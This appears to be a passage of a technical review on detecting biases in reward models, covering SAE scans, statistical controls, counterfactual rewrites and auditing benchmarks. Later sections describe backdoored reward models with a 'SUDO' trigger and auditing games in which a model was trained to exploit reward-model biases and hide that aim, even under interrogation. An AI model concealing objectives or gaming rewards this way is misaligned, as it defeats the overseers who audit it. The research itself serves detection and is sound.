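The difference between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) retested the same ten models with 263 words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "capability") or communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best of something and half for the worst.

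On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. The effects were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The contrast was clearer among the ten highest-scoring tokens, which included five communion words and no agency words in the average Gemma-based model, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the average Llama-based one.

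Christian and colleagues traced this back to the language models from which the reward models start. Before any reward training, Llama already gives agency words relatively high probabilities, and Gemma does the same for communion words. To look beyond the word list, they used the idea behind DPO, which treats the log-ratio of two models' probabilities as an implicit reward. The plain log-ratio is dominated by junk, because a token that both models consider nearly impossible can still have an enormous ratio. They therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ in Gemma and $q$ in Llama:

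$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

If Gemma gives a token a probability of 0.1% and Llama gives it 0.0001%, the log-ratio is -6.9, but the weighted score is only -0.003. If Gemma gives it 40% and Llama gives it 10%, the log-ratio is -1.4, but the weighted score is -0.35. When a small Llama model was compared with a small Gemma model using the weighted score, "Freedom" ranked first at the Llama end, and "Love" ranked second at the Gemma end, behind a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

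The ten public models differ in many ways besides their base, so the researchers also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With a different dataset, the gap nearly closed after about 100,000 pairs. In a smaller experiment, a reward model based on Qwen, which leans even further towards communion than Gemma, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The gap was also large in two public models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method is designed to preserve the base model's language abilities and may also preserve its leanings.

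So labels aren't the only source of unwanted preferences, and an audit of the preference data can miss some of them. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning doesn't help either if the policy and the reward model share a base model, because it keeps the policy close to a starting point with the same leaning. No one has tested whether a chatbot trained this way would talk more about freedom.

### Rubrics that imitate a reward model

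OpenAI has tried to describe a whole reward model in words. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, search for a written rubric that makes a language-model judge choose the same answers as the reward model. If $P_{\text{RM}}$ and $P_{\text{judge}}$ are the probabilities of preferring one answer to another, the best rubric minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{RM}},\, P_{\text{judge}})\big]$$

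If the reward model prefers an answer with probability 0.9, a judge that assigns 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.23, and one that assigns 0.4 gets 0.55. A second language model writes the rubrics and is trained with reinforcement learning to lower the penalty. Between rounds, its instructions also change to reflect which earlier rubrics worked.

Sodhi and colleagues applied the method to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first favoured concrete output ("even if minor inaccuracies") and included a preference for accepting the user's premise over questioning it. The rubric for the second penalised made-up specifics, menus of options and long refusals. The prompts and answers also differed between the groups, so the contrast doesn't come from the raters alone.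 A third reward model, trained on people's judgements of web page designs, gave a good-looking page with broken buttons a higher score than a plainer one.

For the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's choices reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' own labels. Sodhi and colleagues think that the reward model smooths out noise in the labels. Guessing would get 50%, and a capable judge with no rubric would presumably do much better, so it is unclear how much of the 76% comes from the rubric. A bias as small as the goblin habit could easily fall within the 24% of pairs that the rubrics get wrong.

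Each line of a rubric is best treated as a hypothesis. A line about accepting the user's premise might itself improve the judge's agreement, or it might be there only because other lines in the same rubric improve it. Deleting one line at a time and measuring agreement again would help distinguish these cases. Rewriting answers so that they question the premise would test the reward model directly, as *RewardExplainer* does with its own explanations.

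### Shortcuts in the preference data

One can also search the data without a reward model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns, such as whether an answer has more than five list items, and to write each one as a line of code that returns true or false. The method runs the code on every example and keeps the patterns that are significantly associated with a label in one half of the data and again in the other.

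They applied this to RewardBench 2 and found mostly familiar patterns. In the part about staying on topic, length and formatting were associated with rejected answers. In the safety part, the odds of being the chosen answer were 161 times as high with an apologetic refusal as without one. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

These patterns describe a benchmark. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward model on them, and an apologetic refusal may be the right answer to a dangerous request. Their experiments on text classifiers show that a classifier doesn't always use the patterns in a dataset. They found ten patterns in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, then edited each pattern out of the text to see whether the classifier's prediction changed. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them, and its successor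 RoBERTa on six. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 affected neither. On film reviews, 13 patterns that passed the statistical filter and were common enough to test had no measurable effect on BERT.

Reward models do pick up some shortcuts from their data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that reward models trained on two sets of human preferences learned incidental facts about the datasets, such as which language model had written an answer, and relied too much on length and compliance when scoring new pairs. A search of the training data can therefore suggest good candidate biases, as long as someone then tests them on the reward model's scores.

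### What looking inside adds

The most thorough comparison of SAEs with simpler methods used ordinary language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to checking whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, it compares probes trained on SAE features with five standard methods that use raw hidden states.

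The researchers chose each method on validation data and only then looked at the test result, as a practitioner would. Choosing on the test data would have favoured whichever side had more methods to try. They then asked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the test result. With plenty of data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't help with few examples or very unequal classes either. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes were no better when some labels were wrong, and often worse when the test data differed from the training data. They seemed useful for spotting spurious correlations and mislabelled examples, but the researchers found that simple methods could do this as well.

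This is a good reason to start with a plain linear probe when testing for a bias that someone has already named. It applies less to open-ended scans, which have no labelled examples to learn from.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* comes closest to a head-to-head test on reward models, by comparing detectors for altered texts. The table shows the percentage of harmlessness pairs that each detector classified correctly for the poisoned reward model. It adds the study's simpler baselines to the results given earlier.

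| Detector | Paraphrase | Injected phrase | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw states | 49.2 | 81.0 | 53.3 |
| Neural network on principal components | 48.6 | 71.1 | 34.5 |
| Neural network on raw states | 51.4 | 73.6 | 54.3 |
| Neural network on SAE features | 92.7 | 98.2 | 92.7 |

SAE features had a much smaller advantage on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into false answers. The network using raw states recognised 88.7% of the trigger-word pairs, compared with 99.3% for SAE features. All of these detectors look inside the model, so the study doesn't show whether that was necessary. A detector that used only scores could delete each word of the prompt in turn and check whether the preference between the two answers flips. This takes 100 extra scores for a 50-word prompt, and deleting "SUDO" should restore the original preference in most cases.

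Only Wang and colleagues have reported trying both approaches to finding unknown biases. They say their first attempts to find undesirable SAE features that raise the reward were "not as fruitful" as the search with rewrites, though they still think the SAE approach deserves more work. They give no details, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the feature scans described above, which found few surprises.

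Rare triggers are the best reason to look inside a reward model. If an attribute appears in one answer in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of missing it, and a language model is unlikely to guess an arbitrary code word. Ranking features by their alignment with the reward head can catch such a word, as described above. But an SAE is also trained on a sample of text, and may not have a feature for a trigger missing from that sample. For single-token triggers, a score-only search could borrow the method of Christian and colleagues and insert each of the 128,000 tokens into a few fixed prompts. This would take a lot of scoring, though not an impossible amount, and it would miss two-word triggers.

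Knowing where a reward model represents a preference is mainly useful for fixing it, and a score search can supply the contrast pairs needed to locate it. For example, a developer could build a probe from the pairs with and without triple spaces and null the direction in an afternoon. A script that cleans up the text before scoring would be even easier, as it would be for Markdown. No such script exists for invented details, and nulling may fail there for the same reason it failed for sycophancy.

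The difference in cost between the two approaches is smaller than it appears. A scan of internals needs the model's weights and a dictionary for each layer, but the SAEs in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* were trained on only about 16 million tokens each, which is very little by the standards of language-model training. Score searches can also be expensive. Wang and colleagues studied a single family of reward models because of the cost of calling the judge, and OpenAI's method trains a language model for every reward model it describes. Access matters more than cost, because an outside auditor who can only submit text and read scores has to use a score search. A developer with the weights can use both methods, and the cheapest order is probably to search the scores first and then use the dictionary only for biases that rewrites can't detect.

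## Testing whether a detected bias is real

Suppose a scan finds a feature that is much more active in answers a reward model scores highly, and a language model labels the feature "apologies". Before acting on this, a developer has to check that the difference in activity is larger than chance would produce among so many features, that the feature responds to apologies rather than to something that usually accompanies them, and that adding or removing an apology changes the score. If the scan finds nothing else, the developer also needs to know how often the same method finds biases that are known to be present.

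### Ruling out chance

The SAEs that Sun and colleagues borrowed to find formatting features have 131,072 features per layer. If none of these had any connection to the reward, testing each one at a threshold of $p < 0.001$ would flag about 131 features per layer, or about 1,311 across the ten layers they searched. Some of these false positives would probably have labels that describe plausible biases.

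The strictest common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in a layer below 5%, each feature needs a p-value below 0.05/131,072, or about 0.0000004. This removes most coincidences but also many real effects of moderate size, such as a length preference split across 22 features.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepts some false alarms and limits their share of the list. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

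$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{q\,k}{m}$$

The procedure then keeps the first $k$ features. With $q = 0.1$ and 131,072 features, the limit for the 200th p-value is 0.000153. If that p-value is 0.00015 and no later one meets its own limit, the procedure keeps 200 features. On average, no more than about 20 of them should be false alarms, though this guarantee can fail when features are correlated in certain ways.

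Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs, which cope better with correlated features. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the labels. A regression receives all the features and all the copies, and each feature competes with its own copy:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

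Here $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is its copy's. A useless feature is as likely to have a smaller coefficient than its copy as a larger one. The number of copies whose coefficients are larger by some margin therefore estimates how many useless features have coefficients larger than their copies' by the same margin.

Enkhbayar tested 512 features of a small text generator for a connection with positive or negative film reviews, and 129 beat their copies by the required margin. For a target of 10% false discoveries, the formula requires that at most 11 copies beat their features by the same margin. The guarantee assumes an accurate model of how the features are distributed, but Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, and SAE features are usually zero most of the time. Enkhbayar also treats the other 383 features as noise or spurious correlations, though some may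 have had effects too weak to detect. The study considered only the most active features, so it would have missed a rare trigger word.

A simpler method is to choose features using half of the prompts and test them again on the other half. Of 131 false alarms in the first half, only about 0.13 would be expected to pass the same threshold again in the second. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of each effect's size, because features at the top of a long list usually rank there partly by luck.

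Interventions need a different control. Besides suppressing the selected features, researchers can suppress random sets of features, as in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, ideally sets with similar activity. One random set gives only a rough comparison. If the selected set has a larger effect than each of 99 random sets, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100.

Running many audits with AI agents makes a false alarm more likely, just as testing many features does. *Distill to Detect* (2026) therefore warns against flagging a model whenever any one audit reports a bias. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one of 30 independent audits will flag a clean model 79% of the time. The study instead counts how many audits report the same preference. In a test on a small language model with a planted preference for owls, 28 of 30 audits did.

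In large datasets, the size and cause of an effect usually matter more than whether it could be due to chance. With 100,000 preference pairs, a correlation of about 0.01 between a feature and the score passes the 0.001 significance threshold, so almost any feature that tracks something about the answers could pass.

### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

A feature can pass every statistical test and still have the wrong label. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* gives an example, although it scanned a text generator, Llama-3.1-8B, rather than a reward model. The researchers took 1,000 solutions that had earned high rewards in reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had earned low ones, called them good and bad reasoning, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the hidden states.

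The silhouette score measures how well the two groups separate by comparing each example's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means the groups form two tight clusters, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The score was 0.005 with all the features and 0.79 with only the features that best distinguished the groups.

Much of this increase comes from selecting the features, because the researchers chose them and measured the separation on the same solutions. An SAE trained on ordinary text scored only 0.01 on these solutions, and 0.02 after the researchers picked its 50 most discriminating features.

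The remaining separation between good and bad solutions had more to do with whether a solution was finished than with its reasoning. Nearly all of the good solutions (99%) had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. All of the good solutions closed their reasoning section properly, compared with 83% of the bad ones. The median length was 1,211 words for good solutions and 453 for bad ones. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases, with no access to the network, separated the groups with an AUC of 0.75 on new solutions. Length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer alone gave an AUC of about 0.70, although this varied a lot between splits of the data.

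A feature labelled "careful reasoning" could therefore be responding to the words "final answer". A developer who believed the label would misunderstand what the reward encourages, although rewarding completeness can be reasonable, since an unfinished solution deserves a low score. Comparing only solutions with a boxed answer would leave about 990 good ones and 690 bad ones, and the presence of a box could not explain any remaining difference between them. The word-counting classifier is an even easier check. If it separates high-scoring from low-scoring answers as well as the SAE features do, the features may reflect only wording.

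### From a label to an effect

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often a feature's label correctly predicts what the feature does. The researchers trained SAEs on four layers of small Pythia language models. They labelled each feature with the token that was most overrepresented as the next token where the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common there as elsewhere. To check whether this rule was too lenient, they applied it to random directions, scrambled features, noisy copies of real features and features that were almost never active. The rule rejected all 16 fakes.

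They then removed each of the most strongly labelled features from the hidden states, using text that had played no part in the labelling, and calculated

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{SE}}$$

Here $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in prediction error where the labelled token comes next, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the increase everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A label passed if $S$ was above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. Of 405 features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that had similar activity but different labels. The labels clearly contained real information, but more than half of them failed the test.

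Some of these failures may come from flaws in the test rather than wrong labels. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers used gradients to construct directions that should affect the labelled token. In the smaller text generator, the test detected 90% of these directions, while 40% of the real features passed. Correcting for the missed 10% would raise that figure only to 44%. In the larger generator, removing the constructed directions often had the wrong effect, so the researchers couldn't validate the test there. A second test, which turned features on where they were normally inactive, supported 65% of the labels, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

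Feature rankings are also poor guides to what an intervention will do. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that, without further assumptions about the network, no statistic based only on observed activations and outputs can predict the effect of pushing a hidden state in a direction in which it doesn't naturally vary. Ordinary text shows only how the output changes along the directions of natural variation, so two networks could give the same output for every observed text and still respond in opposite ways to such a push.

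In four text generators, Guo and colleagues compared two methods for predicting how removing a feature would change the probability of the correct answer. Gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91-97% of cases, while a linear probe on observed activations did so in 17-35%. The probe probably scored below 50% because it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change when a feature is active only earlier in the text. In one example, which they chose afterwards as an illustration, the model had to name the language spoken in Turkey. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the 23rd-ranked one raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%.

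This problem largely disappears at the last layer of a reward model because the reward head is linear. In earlier layers, researchers still need interventions to confirm what a ranking suggests.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Counterfactual rewrites avoid artificial hidden states, but a language model that rewrites an answer usually changes more than it was asked to. It may correct spelling, tidy the formatting or adopt a more polished tone, and the reward model may respond to any of these changes.

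Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting each answer twice. Suppose an answer $y$ has the attribute of interest. The first rewrite, $y^{-}$, removes the attribute, and a second rewrite, $y^{-+}$, puts it back. The usual estimate of the attribute's effect and the RATE estimate are

$$\text{single} = r(y) - r(y^{-}), \qquad \text{RATE} = r(y^{-+}) - r(y^{-})$$

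For an answer that lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the RATE estimate is $r(y^{+}) - r(y^{+-})$. Both texts come from the rewriter, so any unrelated changes it tends to make should appear in both.

To test this, the researchers chose an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They scrambled the spelling of 30% of the words in the reviews that started with one. GPT-4o then rewrote the reviews. The table tracks the reward model FsfairX's scores for one review.

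| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | -7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | -5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | -5.6 |

The single estimate is $-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$, which suggests a large penalty for starting with a vowel. The RATE estimate is $-5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$. Across all the reviews, the single estimate became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

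A theorem in the paper shows that RATE gives the right answer on average under two conditions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and these side effects must change the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. GPT-4o seems to meet the first condition for spelling corrections, because it corrects typos both when adding the attribute and when removing it.

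Length bias is harder to test. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples in which GPT-4o made answers to everyday questions longer or shorter, with scores from ArmoRM. The estimated effect of greater length averages 0.019 points with the single-rewrite estimate and 0.002 with RATE. The difference matters because ArmoRM's average score gaps in Nadaf's tests were at most 0.10 points. Some of the short originals were casually written, without capital letters, and GPT-4o also tidied them up as it lengthened them.

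In their full results, RATE gave much smaller length effects than a simple comparison of long and short answers. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons, which is too strong as a general conclusion because padding clearly raised DeBERTa's scores in Fein and colleagues' experiment. The RATE results are still a good reason to distrust claims of a successful repair. One reward model in the RATE study was designed to reduce several biases in FsfairX, including length, and RATE showed less improvement than the simple comparison did.

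The first condition is doubtful for length. Suppose a short answer scores 1.0, and the first rewrite lengthens it with a useful example that adds 0.5 and padding that adds 0.3, so the long answer scores 1.8. If the second rewrite cuts the padding but keeps the example, the new short answer scores 1.5. The single estimate is 0.8 (1.8 − 1.0) and the RATE estimate is 0.3 (1.8 − 1.5). The 0.3 happens to be more useful to a developer worried about padding, but it isn't the effect of the first rewrite, and a different rewriter might have kept the padding and cut the example.

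The second condition can fail too. If a reward model penalizes hedging only in sloppily written answers, RATE will miss the penalty because the rewriter has tidied up both texts that RATE compares.

Some attributes are also hard to edit. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size". When the text was a question, GPT-4o sometimes answered it instead of rewriting it, until the researchers told it not to. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the rewrites. The rewriting is affordable, at about $60 for two rewrites of 25,000 reviews.

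### Explanations that work in both directions

*RewardExplainer* uses a stricter standard for its proposed explanations. If a reward model prefers one answer because it opens directly, then adding a direct opening to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing the direct opening from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. The researchers tested three proposed explanations for each of 300 pairs of answers. The table shows the percentage of explanations whose edits moved the scores as predicted, using the best of three explainer versions for each reward model.

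| Reward model | Explainer | Adding | Removing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | GPT-4o | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 |
| FsfairX | *RewardExplainer* | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | GPT-4o | 49.8 | 44.3 | 35.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | *RewardExplainer* | 59.4 | 51.7 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | 48.8 | 46.9 | 38.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | *RewardExplainer* | 61.0 | 56.1 | 45.3 |

Even in the best case, more than half of the explanations failed at least one of the two edit tests. Language models wrote all of the explanations after being shown both answers and which one scored higher, so a plausible explanation of a preference is weak evidence until someone tests it.

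The success rates are hard to compare with chance. Any change in the predicted direction counts as a success, however small, so an edit with no systematic effect would succeed about half the time, and two such edits would both succeed about a quarter of the time. But the method discards explanations that don't clearly distinguish the two answers, and the percentages seem to count these as failures. That would explain how GPT-4o can fall below 50% on single edits.

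An edit can also change the score as predicted for a reason other than the suspected bias. One printed example uses the question "Why can cattle fly?" to test the explanation that the reward model prefers a direct answer before any context. The lower-scoring answer was muddled, saying that cattle have wings or the ability to fly but are not naturally capable of flight. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, but this also gave the answer a clear and correct statement that it had lacked. In the higher-scoring answer, the rewriter moved the same statement to the end, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. This drop of 1.3 points is probably a better estimate of the effect of directness than the gain of 2.7.

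AI judges might not catch this kind of problem. They rated the method's rewrites above 9 out of 10 on average for making a minimal edit and preserving everything else. RATE wouldn't help much either if the second rewrite removed the correct statement along with the direct opening. The only remedy is to choose examples where the attribute can change without affecting correctness.

Retraining offers another test. If the biases that *RewardExplainer* finds are real, training a reward model against them should help more than training it on the same amount of general preference data. On a reward-hacking benchmark, RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7% with targeted data and to 76.2% with general data, so the targeting accounts for only 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained. For the Skywork model, it accounts for 0.4 points.

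### The auditing game

Researchers can test a method for detecting bias against a known answer by planting a bias themselves. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built a language model with a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. They then trained it to exploit such biases in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Finally, they asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) recounts that three of the four succeeded.

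Four teams are too few to compare methods, and people can't replay the game without already knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can start it afresh as often as necessary. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, and running many of them in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to solving it. The researchers had used the same game while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate how well the agents would do on an unfamiliar model.

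Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it. They taught it all 52 biases through the documents but left five out of the later training on exploiting them. The model exploited those five as well, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits. After further training to resist interrogation, it almost never revealed this aim, even when the questioner already knew about it.

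Sheshadri and colleagues added up the activity of each SAE feature at the start of the model's turn, across the prompts from their preference training, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these was active where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. It was also active on the invented documents. But in the original Llama, the same feature was mostly active on technical and scientific text, so its usual label would not have suggested reward models. The team already knew what to look for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

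Their SAE was at least trained only on ordinary data. The SAE in the original game had also been trained on the invented documents, which made it more likely to learn useful features. An auditor of a real reward model would often have no such documents to train on.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found more of the individual biases without using the model's internals. They ran the replicated model and the original Llama on ordinary web text and listed the tokens whose logits had risen most often. They could link tokens on the list, which included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "aluminum", to at least a third of the 52 biases. Text in other languages revealed further biases, including a supposed preference for colour words in Spanish answers.

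Tokens were matched to biases with the full list already available, and some matches are loose. For example, "math" was matched to a bias towards telling users that math can be difficult. An auditor who saw only "math" would know which topic to investigate but not what the bias was. The comparison also can't be applied directly to a reward model, because a reward model doesn't produce next-token logits.

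The game is indirect evidence about scanning reward models because the audited system was a policy that had learned false beliefs about reward models. No reward model with these 52 biases was involved. In the replication, a language model decided which answers to reward by counting the biases they exploited. The auditors could also talk to the policy, and its answers contained the behaviour they were looking for. A reward model only returns scores, although its head gives auditors a direction in activation space to start from, which a policy lacks.

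### How success varies with the planted behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An AI agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses per audit, and the audit succeeded if any was right. This rule is generous, because an auditor with one right guess among ten still has to work out which one is right.

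The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools, which used another language model to generate many varied prompts, raised this above 50%. SAEs and the logit lens helped less overall but were sometimes decisive. One audited model subtly opposed AI regulation, and in some versions of it the agent never found this behaviour by default. The SAE tool listed the most active features on 50 generic prompts, and several concerned AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to ask about the subject and find the behaviour.

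The agents didn't always guess correctly, even when they had useful evidence. They often gave up on good tools after a few uses, pursued false leads, or saw the planted behaviour and dismissed it as normal. A method that reliably lists the right feature can therefore have a much lower success rate when someone has to identify the bias from that list.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. Models trained on invented documents were much easier to audit than models trained on example conversations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar dependence in language models with planted biases in clinical reasoning. An interpretability tool tended to find less in gender-biased models that kept more of their original chat quality (a correlation of -0.40). With race bias, it tended to find more in models that were more accurate on clinical questions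 (0.49). A success rate from one set of planted biases may therefore be a poor guide to another, let alone to biases that arise by accident.

### What a clean scan shows

The value of a clean scan depends on the method's recall, the share of real biases that it finds. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the scan, that the reward model has a particular kind of bias, and let $s$ be the recall for that kind. If follow-up tests eliminate all false alarms, the probability that the bias is there after a clean scan is

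$$\frac{\pi\,(1-s)}{\pi\,(1-s) + 1 - \pi}$$

The table applies this formula to a bias that was 50% likely before the scan and to one that was 90% likely. The two lowest recall values are the success rates of Anthropic's auditing agents, used here for illustration.

| Recall | If 50% likely before the scan | If 90% likely before the scan |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 47% | 89% |
| 42% | 37% | 84% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
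| 99% | 1% | 8% |

A clean scan with 13% recall barely changes the probability that a bias exists. Even with 90% recall, a bias that was very likely before a clean scan is still about as likely as not afterward.

Nobody seems to have measured $s$ for internal scans of reward models. It can't be estimated from Wang and colleagues' planted biases, because they added the bonus to the score outside the network, where no scan of hidden states could find it. It can't be estimated from the work on the "SUDO" trigger either, because the researchers knew the trigger in advance. A proper test would need a set of reward models trained on altered preference labels, and auditors who did not know how the labels had been altered. Such models would not be hard to produce, since SAFER's label swaps show that changing a few hundred pairs can be enough to alter a reward model's behaviour.

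Recall also matters when a scan finds something. If a method finds a third of all biases and reports six, the best guess is that about twelve more remain. If the reward model has ten biases and the method has an independent one-in-three chance of finding each, it will find none only 1.7% of the time. Most reward models researchers have examined closely have some unwanted preference for length, formatting or confidence, so a developer whose scan finds nothing should first suspect the scan. Planting one easy bias in a copy of the reward model would show whether the method works at all.

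Average recall can hide large differences between kinds of bias. In *AuditBench*, the agent easily detected flattery, which appeared in nearly every response, but often missed behaviours that depended on the context. A method that finds every common bias and no rare ones might have an average recall of 50%. If that method found no bias, the result would be strong evidence against a general preference for flattery but no evidence against a bias triggered by a secret word. Developers therefore need a separate recall figure for each kind of bias they care about.

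Estimating those figures precisely requires many planted biases. If a method finds all ten biases that researchers plant, its true recall could still be as low as 74% (at the 95% confidence level). To show that recall is above 95%, the method would have to find 59 out of 59.
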